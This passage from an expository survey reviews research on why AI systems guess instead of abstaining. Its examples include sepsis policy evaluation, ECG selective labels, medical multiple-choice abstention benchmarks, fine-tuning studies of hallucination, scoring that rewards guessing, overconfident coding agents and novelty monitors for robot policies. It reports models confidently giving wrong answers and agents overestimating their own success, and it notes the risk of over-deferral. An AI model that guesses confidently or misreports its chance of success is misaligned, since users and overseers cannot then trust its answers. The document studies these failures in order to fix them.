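$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

When a new policy is evaluated on past records, patients count for more if their doctors did what the policy would have done. If the policy always recommends a single action, a patient whose doctors departed from it even once has a weight of zero. Gottesman and colleagues had records for 19,275 patients, averaging 13 steps each. If doctors agreed with a policy half the time at each step, only one patient in 8,192 would match throughout, or about two patients in the dataset.

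*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* shows how severe this problem can be. It evaluated several policies on sepsis patients, scoring them on a scale from −100 (every patient died) to 100 (every patient survived). The effective sample size in the last column is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally reliable estimate.

| Sepsis policy | Estimated score | Effective sample size |
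|---|---|---|
| What doctors actually did | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Always the most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| One of the three most common treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
| Four policies from reinforcement learning | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Treatments chosen at random | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The random policy scores highest because its estimate is based on fewer than two patients. The reinforcement learning policies' scores are not much more trustworthy.

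The paper proposes returning to imitation by grouping similar patients and recommending what doctors most often did for each group. The resulting policy stays close enough to real practice that old records provide some evidence about its performance. Its small advantage over actual care is not convincing, because when the analysis was repeated on different splits of the data, the middle half of the policy's scores ran from 66.8 to 82.9, a range that includes the score for actual care.

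This approach avoids the six-patient problem, but like an imitator, it can miss rare decisions. The paper also includes data on 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis. In one large group, the estimated chance that a doctor would change the drug at a given visit was generally below 7%. A policy that always recommends the most common action would keep everyone in that group on their current drug, including the few whose doctors saw a reason to switch.

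A policy that recommends the most common treatment would also follow guidelines too often. In the arthritis data, the most common first treatment was the type that guidelines recommend, so the policy would recommend it even for patients whose doctors had deliberately chosen something else. One version of the method reduces this problem by listing the two or three most common treatments and letting the doctor choose, but the list can still omit an unusual treatment that is correct for the patient.

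### When doctors stop life support

Cardiac arrest patients often remain in a coma after their hearts restart, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one American medical centre. The neurological outcome was known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital. Nobody knows whether the other 1,429 would have woken up, because doctors withdrew or limited life support for 867 of them and the remaining 562 suffered multiple organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

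This cohort, unlike the AI Clinician's, keeps the patients whose treatment stopped, but it has the most severe form of the selective labels problem.

#### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Suppose 100 patients have the same test results. Doctors believe such patients rarely recover, so they withdraw life support from 90, who die. Of the 10 who continue, 3 recover. Someone who counts the 90 deaths that followed withdrawal as failures to recover will estimate a 3% chance of recovery. That estimate will seem to confirm the doctors' belief and give the next doctor who sees it even more reason to withdraw treatment.

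Using only the 10 patients who continued treatment gives an estimate of 30%, but doctors probably kept treating them because they looked more promising. The true rate under continued treatment could be anywhere from 3% to 93%.

Shen and colleagues' cohort has the same two problems. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, but the recovery rate falls to 29% if every unknown outcome counts as a failure. About two-thirds of the patients with unknown outcomes had the most severe grade of illness after the arrest, compared with 9% of those who recovered.

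#### Asking experts what would have happened

In earlier research, three to five specialists had read an anonymised summary of each of the 1,429 patients' cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital if life support had continued. They picked one of seven ranges, from no chance to more than 50%, and most of their answers were 1% or lower.

Shen and colleagues trained a network $f$ on both kinds of patient, with the loss

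$$L = L_{\text{known}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x_j)-\tilde{p}_j\bigr)^2$$

The first term compares predictions with actual outcomes where these are known. The second covers the $m$ training patients with unknown outcomes, where $x_j$ describes patient $j$ and $\tilde{p}_j$ is the experts' average estimate. A larger $\lambda$ makes the network follow the experts more closely. In the last two rows below, the researchers also gave extra weight to patients known to have had poor outcomes.

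| Training | Ranking of known cases (AUROC, higher is better) | Squared error on known cases (Brier score, lower is better) | Average gap from the experts on unknown cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong weight on the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who recovered than to one who did not. It is nearly the same for all three models, so a researcher who checked only AUROC would think them equally good. But on the cases with unknown outcomes, the model trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points and was generally much more optimistic.

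Agreement with the experts made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. Predicting a 68% chance of recovery for everyone would give a squared error of about 0.218 on the known cases, slightly lower than the moderate model's error and far lower than the strong model's. Both models still ranked patients well, but their predicted chances of recovery were much too low for many people who recovered.

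The results cannot show which model is most accurate for the unknown cases. The experts may be right that most of these patients had almost no chance. They may also share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment, and a model that matched them perfectly would then help perpetuate a self-fulfilling prophecy. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as opinions. Every model also had to give a probability for every patient, with no option to abstain when the data could not support one.

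### Patients whom doctors did not test

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test, in which they pass a catheter into the heart's arteries, so the training labels exist only for patients they chose to test.

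One study trained three ECG models to predict which catheterised patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. Within that group the models did fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. When they were applied to emergency patients who had received neither a catheter nor a stress test, the AUROCs for predicting a major cardiovascular event within 30 days fell to between 0.381 and 0.478. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the models tended to give higher scores to the patients at lower risk.

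#### How the ranking reverses

Some forms of the disease leave no trace on an ECG. A doctor may still suspect them from the patient's symptoms or a blood test, which the model does not see. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients with hidden disease. For a patient with ECG $x$, let $a(x)$ be the chance of being tested if hidden disease is present and $b(x)$ the chance if it is not. Among tested patients, the odds of hidden disease are

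$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

Among untested patients, the last factor is $(1-a(x))/(1-b(x))$.

Suppose 5% of patients have hidden disease whatever their ECG looks like. Doctors test patients with a normal ECG 90% of the time if they have hidden disease, because of their other symptoms, and 10% of the time if they do not. When the ECG is abnormal, doctors test 90% of patients either way. Suppose also that the kind of disease an ECG can reveal affects 5% of patients with a normal ECG and 20% of those with an abnormal one. Adding the two kinds of disease gives these approximate risks:

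| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 37% | 25% |
| Untested patients | 6% | 25% |

A model trained on the tested patients correctly learns that a normal ECG means higher risk in that group. Among untested patients, a normal ECG means lower risk, so even a perfect model of the training data would rank them in the wrong order.

#### Choosing what to predict

Schubert and colleagues tested this explanation by training models on a Chinese dataset in which every patient had undergone catheterisation, then applying them to the same untested American patients. The model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.709, while the model for unstable angina, which may not show, had an AUROC of 0.310. In the tenth of patients with the lowest unstable-angina scores, 34.3% had a major event, compared with 5.7% in the tenth with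 the highest scores. A model for all the types combined had an AUROC of 0.517, close to chance.

A major event within 30 days is an imperfect proxy for a missed diagnosis, because people can have such events for other reasons. But using a different outcome is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, since the blocked-artery model predicted the same events reasonably well.

In simulations, reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones prevented the reversal when the weights used both the ECG and the information that had prompted doctors to test, but not when they used the ECG alone. Real records often leave out what prompted the test. A hospital that used such a model to decide who can safely go without a test would be relying on it for the patients about whom it is most misleading.

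### Language models with an option to abstain

Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models abstain when a multiple-choice medical question gives them the option.

#### Removing the correct answer

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on two sets of medical exam questions and on real clinical cases from a medical journal. Fifteen were open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The researchers replaced the correct answer to each question with an abstention option, which appeared alongside one to three wrong answers, or up to four in one of the exam sets.

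On the real cases with three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time. The rate fell to 25% when the option was worded "I don't know" and to 20% when it was worded "I need assistance". The rest of the time, it chose a wrong answer. Random guessing would have led to abstention 25% of the time. GPT-4o chose "None of the above" about 30% of the time.

The wording may explain some of this difference. If a model identifies the right diagnosis and it isn't listed, "None of the above" is accurate but "I don't know" is not. The journal's questions also cover what the doctor should do next, and the second-best option may sometimes be defensible. Neither point justifies choosing a wrong answer over a request for help in 80% of cases.

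Guo and colleagues then offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together, and asked models to choose the second if they were unsure. On the real cases, the 17 models chose "I don't know" 5% of the time on average and a wrong answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. Adding that option raised its rate of wrong answers on the real cases by 3 percentage points, but lowered it by 6 points when the model reasoned step by step first.

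Larger models were better at finding the correct answer when it was offered, but they were not correspondingly better at abstaining. Like the test of robot planners, these tests could not detect over-deferral, because they never offered the correct answer alongside an option to abstain.

#### Removing a key fact

In *CLEAR* the patient's details are complete and the problem is in the answer list. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) covers the more familiar clinical problem of a doctor who lacks information. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, has four versions of each question: the original, the original with an abstention option, one with a key fact removed, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose which fact to remove. The models tested included Llama 3, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and the newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-4.1.

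The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. They used 30% of the questions to set a cut-off so that the set should contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. Adding the abstention option enlarged the sets more than removing the key fact did. This suggests that the format of the question affected the models' uncertainty more than the available information about the patient did, but some of the increase may come from having one more option to include.

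The clearest result comes from a small check on Qwen models. Human annotators reviewed 49 questions with a fact removed and judged that a clinician would have abstained, asked for more information or ordered more tests in 38 of them. The model abstained in only 5 of those 38. It also abstained in 2 of the other 11, so it did not often abstain unnecessarily.

The instructions could be partly responsible. They stated that one option was correct and told models to make their "best effort" to select it, which reads as encouragement to guess.

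#### Adding a warning

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) on 500 exam questions. In one experiment they left the clinical details unchanged but added increasingly strong warnings that some information might be missing. Accuracy hardly changed, and GPT-5 stayed between 82% and 84%. This is reasonable because nothing was actually missing. GPT-5 was the only comparatively well-calibrated model of the five, and it was slightly underconfident.

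In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the correct answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models differed considerably in how often they chose it, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence. The researchers measured these errors separately, as the share of all questions on which a model is wrong and its stated confidence is above a threshold. This measure is useful in medicine because a doctor is more likely to catch a mistake when the model sounds unsure.

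#### What the tests say about training

All three studies used models older than the GPT-6 generation used in the robot experiments, so their exact rates may not hold for current systems. They also measured behaviour without tracing it to training data. Guo and colleagues attribute the reluctance to abstain to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer, but they did not test this. All their open models had been through instruction tuning, and they did not compare them with versions from before that stage.

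Other possible causes are a lack of demonstrations of abstention and practice on exam questions, which almost always list a correct answer. A model trained on many such questions would probably learn to pick the most plausible option every time. These explanations predict much the same results on a multiple-choice test, so separating them requires experiments that change only the training examples.

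## Evidence from language model fine-tuning

A researcher can fine-tune two copies of the same language model on the same questions, changing only the answers. This directly tests whether a model guesses because it copied people who answered.

### Why copying answers can teach guessing

Suppose someone writing fine-tuning examples is asked for a minor novelist's birthday, looks it up and writes down the date. If the model learned this date in pretraining, the example trains it to state facts it learned. Otherwise, the example trains it to state a date it never learned. The example looks the same in both cases because it contains only the question and the writer's answer.

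In the second case the loss favours guessing. Suppose each possible response is a single action, and the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over 365 dates. Its loss on the correct date is then $\ln 3650$, or about 8.2. If it instead spreads all of its probability evenly over the dates, the loss falls to $\ln 365$, or about 5.9, even though the model has learned nothing about when the novelist was born.

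Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give a general version of this argument. A model can fit familiar examples one by one, using what it learned in pretraining. For unfamiliar examples, it can lower the loss quickly by learning a single "blind guess" that ignores the question:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

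Here $s_i$ is the target response in example $i$, and $P$ is a single probability distribution over responses, used for every unfamiliar question. With the usual fine-tuning loss, $P_{\text{unf}}$ assigns each response a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would default to this distribution on any unfamiliar question. Ordinary networks similarly default to the best constant answer, but that answer depends on the whole training set, not just the unfamiliar examples.

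### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

To test the prediction, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a collection of short factual questions. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 12 answers to each question from the model and used the number of wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then trained three models on different answers.

| Answers in the training data | Result as test questions became less familiar |
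|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" responses, regardless of familiarity | No change in how the model divided its responses |

The third model shows that admissions of ignorance in a dataset must be paired with questions the model cannot answer. Otherwise, it will decline easy questions as readily as hard ones.

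Another experiment used multiple-choice exam questions. When half of the unfamiliar training examples had the answer B and half had C, the model's choices on unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the training answers were spread evenly over all four letters, its guesses were too. This result supports the idea that the model copies whatever responses it was trained to give on unfamiliar examples, since choosing B is neither bold nor cautious.

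These experiments used one fairly small model, and the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions. They do not show that a model trained to admit ignorance about trivia will also admit it about other subjects, such as a patient's symptoms.

### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the related risk that training on unfamiliar facts damages a model's use of what it already knows. They collected 170 answers from Google's PaLM 2-S to each of a set of factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?" They labelled a fact unknown if none of the answers was correct, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

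The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If training stopped then, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the unknown facts had considerably reduced its accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the most securely known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

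A linear formula described the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ and $U$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. Accuracy therefore falls by about 0.8 percentage points when the model learns additional unknown examples amounting to a tenth of the training set. The effect was smaller, but still present, for kinds of question that did not appear in training. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge did not support.

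However, their main experiment measured accuracy, and the model answered every question throughout, so it could not show a model changing from admitting ignorance to guessing. In a smaller experiment, the researchers took a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, because the model declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

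#### A different explanation for the lost facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main experiment with newer models and reached a different conclusion about what caused the result. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

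The researchers then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets trained the model to name a country for a place it knew nothing about. If the damage came from the model copying this habit of answering without knowledge, it should have been similar for both sets. But after training on a million invented facts, accuracy on the old facts had fallen by 39 points with the name-like places and by no more than 4 with the codes. In a test with 10,000 facts and names of intermediate kinds, the drop in accuracy grew steadily as the names became more similar to real cities in the model's internal representations.

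Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones stored in a similar way. If $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ are the model's internal representations of two places, teaching it which country the first is in changes its country scores for the second in proportion to $k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}}$. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. The same kind of product determined how far a suppressed deferral score would spread from one situation to another.

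This is strong evidence that copied guessing is not the main reason for the lost facts. It is not quite conclusive, because a habit of answering might also spread less readily from strange codes than from ordinary names. It also does not affect the TriviaQA result, which concerned questions the model could not answer in the first place. Fine-tuning can teach a model not to admit that it lacks an answer, separately from making it forget answers it had.

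### Deleting, repeating and rewriting examples

Real fine-tuning sets mix many kinds of request, and nobody has marked which ones the model finds unfamiliar. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to find the individual examples in such a set that most affect abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more:

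$$I(z_i) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

$\nabla L(z_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z_i$, $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and $f$ measures the probability the model assigns to abstaining responses to 300 test questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. A positive $I$ predicts that giving the example more weight will make abstention more likely.

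In one example that the method rated as helpful, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines because she is fictional. In one rated as harmful, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the response compares them even though the question made it easy to admit ignorance.

Luo and colleagues selected 2.5% of the training data and retrained four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their responses. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Changing them to abstentions made the models abstain on more unanswerable questions, and changing them to answers made the models abstain on fewer. Rewriting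 the responses to randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect.

It makes sense that deletion failed, because removing a bad answer does not add a demonstration of abstaining, and the other 97.5% of the data still contains many answers. Doubling the weight of helpful examples did little, which is harder to explain because some of those examples already showed a model declining. The influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to give new responses, but not reliable for identifying which of the original examples had made the model abstain. Some of the gains from rewriting faded later in training.

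### Signals that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning might make a model guess by destroying its internal signs that something is wrong with a question, or by changing how it responds to signs that remain. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested which happens in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a question-answering dataset until its answers rarely expressed ignorance, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations, to distinguish questions with false premises from ordinary ones.

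The probes worked well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned model without adjustment, so fine-tuning had left the relevant signals largely intact. When the researchers trained the model on examples of admitting ignorance, much of its earlier behaviour returned within 60 steps, which is very fast for relearning a lost ability.

Restoring some of a fine-tuned model's weights to their original values, with small corrections, made the model better at refusing selectively. On a test about things that do not exist, the difference between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions rose from 13.8 to 35.8 percentage points. Its accuracy on the fine-tuning task barely changed, at 30.3% compared with 30.65%.

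The study's probe evidence supports a narrower claim than its title. A false premise is often visible in a question's wording, so a probe can succeed by detecting that the question is odd. The question about the novelist's birthday is worded normally, so a model could be good at spotting false premises but have no internal sign that it doesn't know the date.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in models that write out their reasoning. They gave the models maths problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Qwen3-14B did so for 54% of the problems and a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for only 17%. In the other attempts, the models sometimes invented the missing information and sometimes repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length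 limit.

The researchers interrupted these failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular attempts, the model then abstained correctly. Probes also distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy in most models by the end of the reasoning. When asked at the interruptions why a problem was unanswerable, the models often explained correctly, but this is weaker evidence because the question itself reveals that the problem is flawed.

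#### How the decision to answer forms

If the warning signs are present, something must outweigh them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for it in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score $z$. The researchers measured its preference for answering as

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

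where the two scores belong to the highest-scoring token that could begin an answer and the highest-scoring one that could begin an abstention. For one unanswerable question $\Delta$ was 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one ($e^{3.25}\approx 26$). The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the models went on to do 97.6% of the time.

An answerable question had a higher $\Delta$ than an unanswerable one in an average of 81% of random pairs, so the models distinguished the two types. But $\Delta$ still favoured answering for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

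$\Delta$ is approximately a sum of contributions from the network's parts, so Nguyen and colleagues could work out which parts raised or lowered it. About 5% of the parts typically accounted for the decision. The parts that pushed the network towards answering acted in earlier layers than those that pushed it towards abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

Strengthening the later parts a thousandfold left the rate of unjustified answers largely unchanged, whereas strengthening the answering parts tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions. A small additional network, given the activity of both kinds of part, chose between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more accurately than $\Delta$ did. The information was therefore available, but the model lost some of it when combining the two kinds of activity.

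The study examined all ten models only after instruction tuning, so it describes how a model comes to guess but cannot show whether copied answers created that mechanism.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

The largest test of abstention across different kinds of question is *AbstentionBench* by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much medicine to give a dog who was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating her weight. The researchers tested 20 models and used another language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. The judge was right about 88% of the time on a sample that people had checked.

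Making models larger had almost no effect on how often they abstained when they should, and training them to reason made them abstain less often. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with similar models that had not had this training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in maths and science. They often made up the missing details, and some gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Allowing more reasoning generally improved accuracy on reasoning tasks but reduced abstention further.

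Both models had learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from other models. This fits the copying explanation, since a collection of solved problems contains few examples of recognising that a problem has no solution. But the models that wrote those solutions may have learned from rewards for correct answers, and the imitators could have picked up a habit that those rewards produced.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a saved version from each stage of its training. Fine-tuning as a whole increased abstention compared with the pretrained model, except on questions that lacked necessary context. However, the final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention.

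### Scoring as a rival explanation

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing. Developers who choose training methods by their benchmark results will tend to favour models that guess.

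A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, guessing is worthwhile only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, it should be more than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues also show that models learn to make false statements before any fine-tuning, even from error-free text. Suppose we use a model's own probabilities to classify statements as valid or invalid. Under conditions that usually hold after pretraining, the model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate at this classification. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share of false answers should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of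 birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. A model can therefore give false birthdays before it sees any human answers in fine-tuning data, though those answers can affect whether it later learns to say that it doesn't know.

#### Experiments that separate the two causes

The scoring argument is mainly theoretical, but an earlier experiment by Kang and colleagues isolates the effect of scoring. They trained models by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options scores an average of $(2 - 3\times3)/4 = -1.75$, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, models trained with the −3 score for abstaining increasingly guessed, while those trained with the 0 score increasingly abstained. Only the reward for abstaining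 differed, so scoring alone can determine whether a model learns to guess or abstain on unfamiliar questions.

The TriviaQA experiment and the rewriting of influential examples isolate the other cause, because both changed how often models abstained by changing the answers in the training data, with no scores involved. Either cause is therefore enough to change abstention in small models. The Tülu result suggests that scoring also matters in a realistic training process, because abstention fell at the stage that rewarded correct answers. The 24% drop in the two reasoning models does not favor either explanation, for the reason given above.

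None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes to guessing in the leading commercial models. If copying is the main cause, better example answers may be enough, but a later training stage that rewards only accuracy could undo their effect.

### Agents that expect to succeed

An agent working on a long task needs to judge whether it is likely to finish, so that it can hand the work back if not. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each attempt, another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. The table shows its average estimates part-way through the attempts and after it had seen the finished code.

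| Model | 25% of the way | 75% of the way | Finished code | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The confidence estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, and Opus 4.5's fell slightly more in the successful ones. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted successful attempts about as often as failed ones.

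Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher. An agent that asked for help only below that level would have carried on in most of the cases where it needed help. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the share of overconfident estimates for failed attempts from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad code almost equally, so it did little to help tell them apart.

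Training only on successful runs could cause this overconfidence, but the study did not examine training data. All three models have since been superseded.

### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge introduced in October 2026, allows a comparison of newer models. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly correct answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

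The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Lucky guesses count as correct, so the rate excludes them.

The lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the questions it does not get right, and it declines to answer the rest.

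A model that knows a lot can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers overall, which is how Fable 5.2 leads on the net score. But its wrong answers are a problem for a user who needs to know which answers to check.

The rate can also change quickly between versions. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the improvement must have come from declining more often when the model did not know the answer. A model also does not need broad knowledge to have a low rate, since the very small LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest on the current test, at 8%. But a model can also get a low rate by deferring too often.

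## Detecting unfamiliar situations from successful demonstrations

A policy trained without demonstrations of deferral can still stop at the right time if a separate program monitors it. The monitor computes a novelty score, which rises as the situation looks less like the training data, and halts the robot or calls a person when the score passes a threshold. This avoids the problem of the two operators at the empty table, because the engineer decides what happens after an alarm and the policy does not have to infer it from the demonstrations.

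A monitor can detect unfamiliar situations without recordings of failures. Successful demonstrations show which situations the policy has practised, so the monitor can flag any that look different, such as an empty table when every demonstration had an object on it. This approach works only to the extent that the policy should stop in unfamiliar situations and continue in familiar ones.

### Novelty scores

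#### Distance and density

The simplest scores measure how far the current observation is from the recorded ones. A change in lighting alters every pixel of an image, so most methods first use a network, often the policy's own, to reduce the image to a list of features $e$. A method called PCA-KMeans compresses the features further with a projection $P$, groups the familiar ones into clusters with centres $c_j$, and uses the distance to the nearest centre:

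$$u = \min_j \lVert Pe - c_j \rVert$$

A density score instead estimates how probable the observation is, given the training data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called logpZO, which uses a network trained to turn recorded observations into standard Gaussian noise. The score is $\lVert z \rVert^2$, the squared length of the network's output $z$. A familiar observation should produce a score typical of Gaussian noise, while an unfamiliar one may produce a higher score. In some of the paper's tasks, an observation has 274 values. Gaussian noise with that many values has a squared length of about 274, usually give or take 50, so in the ideal case a score of 400 would be a strong sign of novelty.

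Both kinds of score depend on the features. The empty table will be scored as familiar if the features do not encode that the bottle is missing, and a new tablecloth will be scored as unfamiliar if they encode its colour. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

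#### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of policies trained on the same demonstrations from different random starting weights. Training pushes them all towards the recorded actions, so they should agree in familiar situations, but nothing in the data makes them agree elsewhere. If $a_j^{(k)}$ is the $j$-th of the $d$ numbers in policy $k$'s proposed action, the score is the average variance across policies:

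$$u = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \operatorname{Var}_k\bigl[a_j^{(k)}\bigr]$$

Training and running several copies of a large VLA policy takes a lot of compute. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) use a substitute that needs less. They make four copies of one trained policy, add small random changes to the copies' weights, and compare the copies' plans with the original's. When they tested this on $\pi_{0.5}$ in LIBERO-PRO scenes with moved objects, the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones was 0.96 in one group of tasks but only 0.64 in another, where the four other scores they tried did worse.

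Disagreement between the policies in an ensemble doesn't reveal mistakes they all make. If the bottle was in the same place in every demonstration, all the policies may reach for that place when the bottle is gone. Very strange situations could reduce disagreement if every policy falls back on the same constant action, the one that best fits the demonstrations overall.

#### Error against a fixed random network

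This score uses two networks. The first, $g$, has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. Training adjusts the second, $f$, to reproduce those outputs on recorded situations. The score for a new input $x$ is the remaining error:

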